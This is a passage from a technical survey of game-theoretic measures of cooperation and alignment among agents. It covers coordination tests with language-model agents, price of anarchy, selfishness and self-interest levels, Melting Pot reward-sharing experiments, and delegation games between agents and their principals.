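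Policy-based measures need no reward function, which makes them especially useful for language-model agents. Hayler and colleagues tested such agents in a game called Cat & Dog. The first player sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall and can turn on a lamp or leave it off, without losing points either way. The second player sees the lamp and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to remove the wall and show the second player the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

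The lamp would be a perfect signal if both players knew what it meant, but they cannot agree on a code. If $p$ is the probability that the second player interprets the signal as intended, signalling earns an expected $10p - 10(1-p)$ points when the second player guesses. This exceeds the guaranteed 5 points only if $p$ is above 0.75.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that either code was arbitrary but still treated a lit lamp as meaning a cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. Both players were instructed to maximise their joint reward, so it would be wrong to take these low scores as evidence of conflicting goals.

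More capable models didn't reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose to remove the wall, while several much stronger models relied on the lamp. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases under the original instructions, but in only about 5% when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then turned the lamp on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

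After a short instruction not to rely on arbitrary codes, the models in the cross-play test consistently removed the wall, which guaranteed them 5 points. The improvement suggests that the earlier failures came from the players' conventions and reasoning. In repeated versions of the game, the instruction was a disadvantage because it made players keep giving up points for the safe option when they could have developed a code over several rounds.

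One advantage of studying language models is that researchers can put a model in exactly the same situation 100 times, as Hayler and colleagues did, and estimate its policy even for situations that rarely arise in normal play. They can also change details that should not affect an agent's goals. Translating Cat & Dog into German, or replacing "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, left the payoffs unchanged but altered how several models played. A difference between two agents is poor evidence that they want different things if it disappears under such changes, and much better evidence if it persists even after the agents have had a chance to agree on conventions.

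## Measuring what selfish play costs the group

Game theorists calculate how much a group loses if every member competently pursues its own payoff, or how large a stake the members would need in one another's payoffs to prevent that loss. Comparing two agents' policies doesn't show how much they lose through conflict, and their total reward doesn't show whether a loss came from conflict or from incompetent play.

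### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy compares the best possible social welfare with the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. With $W$ for the sum of all players' payoffs, it is

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_o W(o)}{\min_{e \in \text{NE}} W(e)}$$

The price of stability divides the same numerator by the welfare of the best equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation totals 6 and the only equilibrium totals 2, so both prices are 3. The traveller's dilemma has a price of anarchy of 200/4, or 50. In the dominated-conflict game, the equilibrium total of 4 is also the best total, so the price is 1. Reward correlation ranks these last two games the other way, rating the traveller's dilemma as more aligned (0.99) than the dominated-conflict game (−0.99).

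In pure coordination, the price of anarchy depends on which equilibria we count. It is 2 if we include the equilibrium in which both players toss a coin, because they then expect a total of 1 out of a possible 2. If we count only equilibria in which players make fixed choices, it is 1. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that even then a price of anarchy of 1 doesn't guarantee a good result, because one player may go left and the other right.

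The price of anarchy is undefined in matching pennies because the two players' payoffs always sum to 0. Adding 1 to every payoff makes every sum 2 and the price of anarchy 1, the same as in the dominated-conflict game.

The price of anarchy therefore depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Apt and Schäfer (2011) note in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the price of anarchy unchanged, but adding a constant doesn't. Adding 9 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma lowers it from 3 to 24/20, or 1.2. Subtracting 1 from every payoff makes the equilibrium total 0 and the price of anarchy infinite. The ratio makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as hours spent in traffic, but rewards in a training environment often don't have one.

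### What each player could have had alone

*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* uses a difference in place of a ratio, which removes the problem with the zero point. For any outcome $a$,

$$\sum_i u_i(a) \;\le\; \max_{a'} \sum_i u_i(a') \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{a'} u_i(a')$$

Stavrianos and Turner compare three totals: what the players actually get, the most they could get together in the game, and what they would get if each could have its own favourite outcome at once. They attribute the gap between the first and second totals to coordination, and the gap between the second and third to alignment. Their measure is the second total minus the third, so it is at most 0.

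| Game | Total in equilibrium | Best total | Sum of own best payoffs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 4 | 200 | 202 | −2 |
| Dominated conflict | 4 | 4 | 13 | −9 |
| Pure coordination | 2 or 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The dominated-conflict game gets the worst score although selfish play leaves the group no worse off. The 9 missing points come from Column's payoff of 11, which it can get only if Row chooses Bottom. If we change that cell from −11 and 11 to −1,011 and 1,011, the measure drops to −1,009, but rational players still choose Top and Right. Stavrianos and Turner acknowledged this sensitivity to implausible outcomes with their example of a lottery win.

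In the traveller's dilemma, the measure misses nearly all of the damage. The travellers together lose 196 dollars in equilibrium, and this loss falls entirely in the first gap, the coordination gap. "Coordination" is a misleading name here, because the loss comes from undercutting, not from failing to agree on a convention. Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective capability also concerns this first gap, between what a group achieves and what it could achieve.

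A score of −2 also means different things in different games. In matching pennies it is the lowest score that the players' own best payoffs allow, since the best total is 0, while in the traveller's dilemma it is about 1% of what is at stake. If the airline paid in cents, the travellers would score −200. Dividing by the sum of the players' ranges, from worst payoff to best, makes the unit irrelevant as long as everyone uses the same one. This gives −0.4 for the prisoner's dilemma, −0.01 for the traveller's dilemma, −0.39 for the dominated-conflict game and −0.5 for matching pennies. The prisoner's dilemma and the dominated-conflict game still score almost the same, although selfish play ruins only the first.

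A score of 0 requires only that some outcome be best for everyone. The stag hunt meets this condition because both hunters prefer a successful joint hunt to any other outcome. Each may still hunt hare for fear that the other will.

### How much sharing would repair the game

Apt and Schäfer ask how much players would have to care about the group before the best outcome for the group became stable. They add a fraction $\alpha$ of social welfare to every player's payoff:

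$$r_i = u_i + \alpha W$$

The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium in fixed choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5. Defecting no longer benefits the player when $\alpha \times 1$ is at least 2, so the selfishness level is 2.

To calculate the level for other games, Apt and Schäfer define the appeal factor of a deviation from the best outcome:

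$$\frac{\text{what the deviating player gains}}{\text{what the group loses}}$$

The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor of any profitable deviation from the outcome with the highest total payoff. If several outcomes share that total, the level is the smallest of their largest appeal factors, leaving out any outcome from which a player could profitably move to another with the same total. In the traveller's dilemma, the most tempting deviation is to claim 99 instead of 100, which gains one traveller 1 dollar and costs the pair 2, so the level is 0.5. With a bonus of $b$ dollars the level is $(b-1)/2$, so raising the bonus from 2 to 50 raises it to 24.5. The price of anarchy is 50 for both bonuses, because the equilibrium doesn't move. The selfishness level is the better guide to how people play this game, since they mostly make high claims when the bonus is small.

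Pure coordination and the dominated-conflict game have a selfishness level of 0. Matching pennies has an infinite level because no pair of fixed choices is stable, and adding the players' total payoff to each player's own can't change that, since the total is the same in every outcome. If players can also choose randomly, the level falls to 0.

The selfishness level of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on the payoff for mutual defection. Lowering that payoff from 1 to 0.1 raises the price of anarchy from 3 to 30 but leaves the selfishness level at 2. Apt and Schäfer proved that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any price of stability above 1. The price measures how much the group loses if self-interest prevails, whereas the selfishness level measures how hard it is to make the best outcome stable.

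Group size can change the selfishness level without changing the price of anarchy. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of a budget to contribute to a common fund, and an organiser multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the players. If the multiplier is 2, the price of anarchy is 2 for any group of more than two. The selfishness level rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.98 for a hundred, because each player gets back less of its own contribution in a larger group.

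The level can also be infinite in games where a little concern for others would recover most of what selfish play loses. Suppose two fishers each choose an effort $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and each earns $x_i(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, or nothing if their efforts add up to more than 1. Their combined earnings are highest when their efforts add up to 0.5, which earns them 0.25 in total. If both fish at 0.25 and one increases its effort to 0.26, it gains 0.0024 and the pair loses 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. For an increase to 0.251, the factor is 249. It grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so no finite $\alpha$ makes the exact optimum stable.

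Apt and Schäfer interpret this to mean that no amount of involvement in the group's welfare will lead the players to choose the optimum. That is true of the exact optimum, but the fishers can come very close. Their best equilibrium achieves 89% of the maximum total with no sharing and 98% with $\alpha = 1$. Calculating the price of stability for every value of $\alpha$, which Apt and Schäfer suggest for future work, is more informative. For the fishers it falls from 1.125 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.02 at $\alpha = 1$.

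### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues ask a similar question in terms of a contract. Before the game, each of $n$ players promises to keep a share $s$ of whatever it earns and to divide the rest equally among the others. Player $i$ then receives

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation remains the better choice for each of them, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row has to compare cooperating with defecting twice, once for each move Column could make.

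| Column's choice | Row's payoff if it cooperates | Row's payoff if it defects | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3s + 3(1-s) = 3$ | $5s + 0(1-s) = 5s$ | $s < 0.6$ |
| Defect | $0s + 5(1-s) = 5 - 5s$ | $1s + 1(1-s) = 1$ | $s < 0.8$ |

Both conditions hold when $s$ is below 0.6, so the self-interest level is 0.6. At exactly 0.6, Row is indifferent if Column cooperates. The level depends on the payoffs, so it can differ between prisoner's dilemmas. Willis and colleagues use a version in which the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, which gives a level of 0.75.

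In a two-player game, a selfishness level of 2 and a self-interest level of 0.6 describe the same amount of sharing. Adding twice the total payoff to a player's own payoff gives that payoff a weight of 3 and the other player's a weight of 2, which is equivalent to each player keeping three-fifths of their payoff and giving the rest to the other player. The measures differ in what the sharing must achieve. Apt and Schäfer require the best outcome to be an equilibrium, whereas Willis and colleagues require each player's part in it to be their best choice regardless of what the others do.

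The traveller's dilemma shows how far apart these can be. Claims of 100 and 100 form an equilibrium if each traveller keeps no more than 0.75 of its payment. But if each keeps between 0.5 and 0.75, every other pair of equal claims is also an equilibrium, including 2 and 2. Claiming 100 is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other traveller claims, only if each keeps no more than half, and at exactly half the travellers have identical payoffs.

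The gap can also occur in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual defection pays 2.25 each instead of 1. The selfishness level is still 2, but a player facing a defector now prefers to cooperate only if $5 - 5s$ exceeds 2.25, so the self-interest level falls to 0.55. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) describe the game that remains after adding only the selfishness level in such cases as a stag hunt. Players no longer have a reason to defect out of greed, but they may still defect for fear of being the only cooperator.

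Players who can talk beforehand may need only one equilibrium to be optimal, while strangers with no reason to trust each other need every equilibrium to be optimal. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring the stronger condition, but found that it often makes the selfishness level infinite. For example, if two players each get 1 when both choose A and 0 otherwise, no amount of sharing rules out the equilibrium in which both choose B.

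Willis and colleagues also propose the contract as a practical remedy for agents that can make binding commitments. Whether an agent wants to sign depends on what it expects the others to do. In the game of chicken, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and worst if both defect. A player who is confident that the other will cooperate has no reason to give up part of the gain from defecting.

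### Sharing with particular players

Equal division wastes some of the shared reward when players depend on only a few of the others. In one of Willis and colleagues' examples, three players stand in a ring. A player who defects earns 1, and a player who cooperates gives 3 to the next player. Under equal division, each cooperator gets back only half of the reward its neighbour shares, and the self-interest level is 0.6. If each player shares only with the one whose choice affects it, everyone can keep 0.75 of their own reward. Willis and colleagues call this the general self-interest level. It is the largest share that the player who keeps the least can keep, across all divisions that make cooperation the better choice for everyone.

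In a ring of ten, players can keep at most 0.25 of their rewards if they divide the rest equally among the other players, but 0.75 if they share with the right neighbour. If each cooperator's 3 is instead spread evenly over the other nine players, no choice of recipients improves on 0.25. The difference between the two levels therefore gives information about who depends on whom, which neither a price of anarchy nor an average correlation provides.

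Group size alone determines little about how acute a dilemma is. Apt and Schäfer study a prisoner's dilemma in which every cooperator gives a fixed benefit to each of the other players. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the selfishness level falls from 0.5 for two players to 0.04 for ten, and they conclude that larger groups have a less acute dilemma. But if players share their rewards, each can keep up to 0.75 of their own and still have reason to cooperate, whatever the group's size. The selfishness level falls because it is a fraction of the group's total reward, which grows with the number of players.

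Willis and colleagues find the best division with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Each player needs a constraint for every combination of the others' choices, so a game with $n$ players has $n \times 2^{n-1}$ constraints. Their program took 86 seconds for 17 players, and each additional player roughly tripled the time.

### Estimating the level in Markov games

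A game where agents move around a grid for thousands of steps has too many policies to list. Roesch and colleagues propose looking for critical states, in which the choice between a cooperative and a defecting policy forms a two-player social dilemma. They calculate a selfishness level for each critical state and assign the highest to the whole game. This is cautious, as they note, because a single state in which one player can badly exploit the other determines the result.

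They could not calculate this number for Cleanup and Harvest, so they set $\alpha$ by hand and found that a value of 100 noticeably improved welfare. With $\alpha = 100$, each agent weights its own reward by 101 and every other agent's by 100. The experiment therefore shows that agents do better with practically a team reward, but it doesn't identify the smallest amount of sharing that would work.

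*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, by Willis and the same three co-authors, estimates that threshold by training agents in three environments from Melting Pot. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are versions of the apple-picking games already described, with seven agents each. Externality Mushrooms has five agents.

The researchers first trained one selfish agent alone, then added others one at a time until the environment was full. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four left enough apples for the patches to regrow, but groups of five to seven picked the patches bare. An agent that picks an apple gets all of the reward, while the slower regrowth affects everybody, so each agent gains less from restraint as the group grows.

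From this selfish start, the researchers used nine steps to raise the share of reward exchanged, with 9,000 training episodes at each step. At the first step, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as each other agent's. At the last, all rewards counted equally, so each of the seven agents kept 1/7 (0.14) of its own reward. They started with selfish agents to make the test hard. If such agents learn to cooperate at some level of sharing, cooperation probably doesn't depend on favorable starting behavior.

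The researchers repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds and averaged the total reward at each level of sharing. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference, to find the levels that did significantly worse (p < 0.1) than the level with the highest average. The estimate is the largest share kept at which the total reward was not significantly lower.

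| Share kept | Commons Harvest, average total | p-value | Clean Up, average total | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 540 | reference | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | reference |
| 0.22 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | – | – | 4,313 | 0.17 |

The self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The Commons Harvest threshold is clear, since the average total almost doubles when the share falls from 0.33 to 0.29. The Clean Up threshold depends on the p-value cutoff. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, a share of 0.29 would also have passed in Clean Up, and the two environments would have had the same estimate.

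Recordings from Clean Up show that before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. Afterwards, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so it received only its share of the others' rewards.

These levels are much lower than the 0.6 of the prisoner's dilemma, but agents in larger groups split what they give away among more partners. An agent that keeps 0.29 in a group of seven gives about 0.12 to each of the other six, so its own reward still counts 2.5 times as much as any other agent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that keeps 0.6 and gives 0.4 weights its own payoff only 1.5 times as much as the other's. Resolving the prisoner's dilemma therefore requires more concern for each individual partner.

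### A dilemma that training had invented

Externality Mushrooms was designed as a public goods problem for five agents. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among the other four, and an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Exchanging rewards didn't raise the total reward, and more sharing slightly lowered it, even though red looks like the selfish choice and green the cooperative one.

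To find out why, the researchers tested groups that combined more cooperative policies with less cooperative ones. In Commons Harvest, an agent always did better by defecting, and the group's total reward rose with every additional cooperator, as the definition of a social dilemma requires. In the mushroom environment, agents generally did better by cooperating, and the total reward was highest with one defector in the group.

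This happens because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green one gets 0.4 immediately and another 0.4 whenever someone later eats one of the new ones. With enough of these later rewards, green is the better choice even for a selfish agent.

When all five agents trained together from scratch, they almost always ate red mushrooms, because the learning algorithm failed to connect present choices with rewards that came many steps later. Agents trained in groups of increasing size found the better policy. A lone agent receives the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom, so it learns early that green is worth eating. Without that gradual training, an experimenter would have seen agents harm the group by eating red mushrooms and could easily have blamed their incentives.

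### What the estimates depend on

Even the successful estimates depend on the algorithm used to train the agents. In Commons Harvest, the seven agents never collected as much together as one agent collected alone. With a team reward, they would all have gained if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh worked. The reference for "full cooperation" was therefore the best total found in training, well below what the environment allows. A better algorithm could raise that reference and move the threshold in either direction.

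Agents' earlier training also matters. In a second set of experiments, agents that had only trained alone went straight into the full group. They learned to cooperate at the estimated self-interest level, and also, more slowly, when they kept slightly more of their own reward. The estimate is thus closer to the amount of sharing that gets agents out of selfish habits than to the amount that makes cooperation possible. In both environments, agents at the estimated level did better than agents with a team reward. The researchers suggest that full sharing makes it hard to tell which of an agent's actions earned reward. *SocialJax* offers the same explanation for a similar result.

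An environment with seven agents takes about 1.4 billion training steps, because there are seven stages of adding agents and nine of increasing the exchange, and each stage runs for 18 million steps on each of five seeds. The result is a range, because the method can't distinguish values between two neighbouring levels of exchange. Five seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty. At a share of 0.46 in Commons Harvest, the standard deviation across seeds was 231, larger than the average of 208.

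The method also gives every agent the same share to keep. That suits environments where all agents have the same abilities and start in random places, but elsewhere it makes agents give up more than necessary. In a small three-player game with irregular payoffs, Willis and colleagues calculated that players could keep 0.36 under equal sharing and 0.49 under the best unequal arrangement. The 2025 paper proposes separate shares for different types of agent as future work. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) addresses social incentives for Markov social dilemmas in which the agents are not interchangeable.

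An equal exchange also can't assign different roles. In another example from Willis and colleagues, the group's total reward is highest only when exactly two of the three players cooperate. Equal sharing can make each such outcome an equilibrium, but it can't determine who defects. If the players choose the defector in advance, an unequal contract can make each player's assigned role their best choice, but some players keep only 3/11 of their rewards.

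All these measures add up the players' payoffs, so they need an exchange rate between them. In Melting Pot the choice is easy, since an apple is worth 1 to whoever picks it. Elsewhere the choice can change the results. If we double Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation totals 9, less than the 10 when Row defects and Column cooperates. The price of anarchy rises from 3 to 3.33, and Stavrianos and Turner's measure moves from −4 to −5. The selfishness level falls from 2 to 1/7, because the outcome to be stabilised is now the one that totals 10. By Willis and colleagues' definition, the game is no longer a social dilemma, since Row's cooperation lowers the total.

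Other definitions of welfare also change the result. If welfare is the payoff of the worst-off player, then cooperating with a defector lowers it from 1 to 0, and the prisoner's dilemma again fails the definition. Stavrianos and Turner point to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each could secure without an agreement. The solution is the same outcome however we rescale either player's payoffs, but they leave open how to build a measure of alignment on it.

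## Separating shared preferences from competence: delegation games

The price of anarchy and related measures evaluate outcomes by the players' own payoffs. Those are the wrong payoffs to use when people have software act for them, because the software may pursue something other than what its user wants. Sourbut and colleagues call this situation a delegation game. It has two payoff tables for the same outcomes, one for the agents, which choose the actions, and one for the principals, the people the agents act for.

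### Two cars and their passengers

In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for taking the Autobahn and 2 for the beachfront road. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road.

| Cars' payoffs | Second car: Autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
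|---|---|---|
| **First car: Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Their passengers see things differently.

| Passengers' payoffs | Second car: Autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: Autobahn** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The Autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get a total of 6 out of a possible 8. Their passengers get a total of 5, but would have got 10 if the first car had taken the beachfront and the second the Autobahn. Whatever the other car does, the first passenger likes the beachfront at least as much as the Autobahn, and the second likes the Autobahn at least as much as the beachfront. The passengers would therefore probably have done much better by choosing for themselves.

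The first car doesn't share its passenger's preference for the beachfront, which is a control problem. The cars also crowd onto one road although splitting up would raise their own total, which is a cooperation problem. Either problem can come from preferences or from competence. A car may take a road its passenger dislikes because its preferences differ or because it miscalculates. Two cars may cause congestion because their preferences conflict or because they can't plan together. Sourbut and colleagues therefore define four measures.

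### Measuring alignment

Both alignment measures start by standardising payoffs, as the reward distances do. Write $m_i$ for the size of an agent's payoffs after subtracting their average (in the experiments, the square root of the sum of squares), and $x_i$ for the result of dividing by $m_i$. The same steps give $\hat m_i$ and $\hat x_i$ for the agent's principal. Individual alignment compares the two:

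$$\text{IA}_i = 1 - \tfrac12\,\lVert \hat x_i - x_i\rVert$$

The alignment score is 1 if agent and principal have identical preferences and 0 if their preferences are exactly opposite. The first car scores 0.24. It would most like to have the Autobahn to itself, while its passenger would most like to have the beachfront to themselves. The second car scores 0.90 and has the same favourite outcome as its passenger.

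Sourbut and colleagues allow other measures of size, but the same measure must be used for standardising and comparing, and it must be strictly convex. The largest-entry measure, which they use for simplicity in a worked version of the example, is not strictly convex. Under that measure, payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 are as far from 1, 1 and −1 as from their exact opposite, 1, 0 and −1.

With the settings used in the experiments, individual alignment is 1 minus the Pearson distance, so it has the same problem of choosing weights. Sourbut and colleagues require every outcome to have some weight, but this doesn't determine how much.

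Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one whose only goal is the welfare of the group:

$$\text{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\lVert \mu - x_i\rVert \qquad\text{where}\qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_i m_i x_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here $\mu$ represents the imaginary agent's preferences. Agents with larger payoffs have more influence on $\mu$, and their distance from $\mu$ is weighted more heavily. The cars' collective alignment is 0.35. The same formula gives 0.625 for their passengers, who agree on the best outcome but not on how to rank the rest.

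### Measuring capability

Alignment depends only on the two payoff tables, while capability depends on what the agents do, so a change in skill can't alter the alignment score. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that if any three of the measures are held fixed, a game exists for every value of the fourth from 0 to 1.

Individual capability is the share of its attainable payoff that an agent achieves, given what the others do. If $\sigma_i$ is the agent's policy and $\sigma_{-i}$ the other agents' policies, then

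$$\text{IC}_i = \frac{u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}) - \min_{\sigma'_i} u_i(\sigma'_i,\sigma_{-i})}{\max_{\sigma'_i} u_i(\sigma'_i,\sigma_{-i}) - \min_{\sigma'_i} u_i(\sigma'_i,\sigma_{-i})}$$

This is the Kosoy coefficient with the agent's own payoff in place of the other player's, so it measures how well the agent serves its own interests.

Collective capability measures how far the agents rise above what selfish play would give them. Let $w$ be the agents' average payoff, $w_*$ the highest average the game allows, and $w_0$ the average in the worst Nash equilibrium. Imperfect agents may do worse than $w_0$, so let $w_\varepsilon$ be the lowest average consistent with their individual capabilities. Collective capability is the number CC for which the agents are sure to achieve at least

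$$w_\varepsilon + \text{CC}\cdot(w_* - w_0)$$

Like the price of anarchy, collective capability uses the worst equilibrium as its baseline. But it is calculated from differences rather than ratios, so adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change it. When both cars take the Autobahn, each has an individual capability of 1 and their collective capability is 0.

The measure doesn't depend on how the agents manage to cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues count a contract or a chance to talk as part of the agents' collective capability. Treating these tools as part of the game would change the game and its incentives, which would mix collective capability with collective alignment. In their scheme, the language models in *CoopEval* had the same collective alignment with and without contracts, and differed only in collective capability.

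Measuring both individual and collective capability from a single observation is awkward. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is always a player's worst available response, so two players who successfully cooperate each have an individual capability of 0 by the formula. These measures make sense only if individual capability describes how agents perform when each acts alone and collective capability describes how they perform together, so an observer needs to see the agents in both settings.

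### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits the principals' welfare regret, which is the gap between the best average payoff they could have had, $\hat w_*$, and the one they get, $\hat w$. For $n$ principals with one agent each,

$$\hat w_* - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\text{IA}_i) \;+\; r\,\big[(w_0 - w_\varepsilon) + (1-\text{CC})(w_* - w_0)\big] \;+\; R$$

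The first term is the damage agents can do by wanting different things than their principals do. The second is the welfare the agents themselves lose through individual mistakes and failure to cooperate. The constant $K$ depends on how one measures size, and $r$ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. The remainder $R$ covers the possibility that agents weigh the principals' interests in the wrong proportions.

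Such a distortion can arise even when each agent has exactly its principal's preferences. Suppose two assistants are arranging a meeting for their users. Monday is worth 4 to the first user and 1 to the second, Friday is worth 1 and 3, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. Monday is better for the users together, with a total of 5 against Friday's 4. But suppose the second assistant's payoffs are ten times its user's. The assistants then get a total of 14 from Monday and 31 from Friday, so they choose Friday if they cooperate perfectly.

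Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents always reach an outcome that is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. The outcome also has the highest total utility only if the ratio $\hat m_i/m_i$ is the same for every pair of principal and agent. The remainder is 0 when these ratios are equal or when all the agents have identical preferences.

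The cars don't meet this condition. The second passenger's payoffs vary three times as much as the first's, while the two cars' payoffs vary equally. If the cars cooperated perfectly, they would be indifferent between the two ways of splitting up, since both give the cars a total of 8. But one way gives their passengers a total of 10, and the other gives 6.

Multiplying an AI system's payoffs by ten changes none of its choices when it acts alone, so it isn't obvious what the size of those payoffs means. Sourbut and colleagues answer that agents who compromise must somehow trade one agent's gains against another's, and that the terms of trade imply a set of weights. These terms may come from the principals' instructions or from exchange rates between goods, and they need not be fair. The condition therefore concerns whose interests prevail when agents compromise.

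The bound can be too loose to help. When both cars take the Autobahn, their passengers lose an average of 2.5 each. With the experiments' settings, for which $K$ can be 1, the bound is 4.3, of which misalignment contributes 3.0. But the passengers' average payoff always lies between 1.5 and 5, so the payoff table already shows that they can lose at most 3.5 on average.

### Bad outcomes from perfectly aligned agents

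Perfect control over each agent doesn't guarantee the principals a good outcome. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.995 and mutual defection pays each 0.005, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If every agent shares its principal's preferences and always plays a best response, both defect. Compared with mutual cooperation, the principals lose 99% of the range between the worst welfare, where everyone gets their lowest payoff, and the ideal welfare, where everyone gets their highest. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this share can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even when the game has only one equilibrium.

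The agents in this game are in conflict, with a collective alignment of only 0.29. No symmetric prisoner's dilemma can reach 0.3 with the experiments' settings. But Sourbut and colleagues' second negative result shows that removing almost all of the conflict doesn't solve the problem. They use a traveller's dilemma in which the number of possible claims grows. The table applies their idea to the version with a 2-dollar bonus.

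| Highest claim allowed | Collective alignment | Share of welfare range lost in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

As the highest claim rises, collective alignment and the share lost both approach 1. Each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable on its own. The agents lack only collective capability, which is 0 in every row.

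People usually make high claims in this game when the bonus is small, so they would score high on collective capability. The score reasonably describes what they achieve but doesn't explain why they achieve it. Travellers can get the same score because they trust each other, follow a social norm or haven't thought of undercutting.

Small individual errors can also be disastrous in combination. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. An agent that chooses A gets 1 if its partner also chooses A, and 0.01 otherwise. An agent that chooses B gets 0.009 if its partner also chooses B, and nothing otherwise. An agent that chooses C always gets nothing. A is always the best choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose A, which is also the ideal outcome. But if both choose B, each gets 0.009 instead of 1, even though that is 90% of the most it could have got given its partner's choice. Sourbut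 and colleagues prove that a game like this exists for any margin of error. They add that many games are much more robust, because nearly rational play in those games always stays close to an equilibrium.

### What collective alignment measures

Collective alignment doesn't appear in the main bound, except through the remainder. It limits a different gap, between the ideal welfare $w_+$ and the highest welfare the game allows:

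$$w_+ - w_* \;\le\; \frac{K\sum_i m_i}{n}\,(1-\text{CA})$$

Stavrianos and Turner measured alignment by summing the same gap over the players. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gap is 2 per player and the bound is 3.5.

For two players whose payoffs are at a Pearson distance of $d$, the formula for collective alignment simplifies to

$$\text{CA} = 1 - \frac{4\,m_1 m_2}{(m_1+m_2)^2}\,d$$

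If both players' payoffs vary equally, the fraction is 1 and collective alignment equals 1 minus the Pearson distance. It therefore ranks the five test games in the same order as reward correlation did.

| Game | Collective alignment | Collective capability in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1 | 1 if the players meet, 0 if they toss coins |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.92 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.08 | 0 |
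| Dominated conflict | 0.02 | undefined |
| Matching pennies | 0 | undefined |

Unlike correlation, the second column of scores shows whether selfish play falls short of the highest possible total. It is undefined in the last two games because selfish play already achieves that total, so cooperation cannot increase it.

The scores change when one player has more at stake. If Row's payoffs in matching pennies are multiplied by ten, the players still have exactly opposite preferences, but their collective alignment rises from 0 to 0.67. That is far above the score for the prisoner's dilemma, where the players agree that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. The score rises because the group's welfare now mostly follows Row's payoff, which puts Row close to the imaginary agent that cares only about the group. Column is far from that agent but has little weight.

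This makes sense because collective alignment is meant to limit the gap between the best total and the ideal. The best total in the enlarged game is 9, not far below the ideal of 11, because choosing Row's preferred outcome lowers Column's payoff only slightly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6 and the ideal is 10. But 0.67 would be a very misleading measure of whether the two players want the same things. Individual alignment doesn't have this problem, because it ignores the size of the payoffs.

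In larger groups, collective alignment is 0 whenever the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. Like the average correlation, it therefore can't distinguish two opposed teams from a free-for-all.

### Experiments with random games

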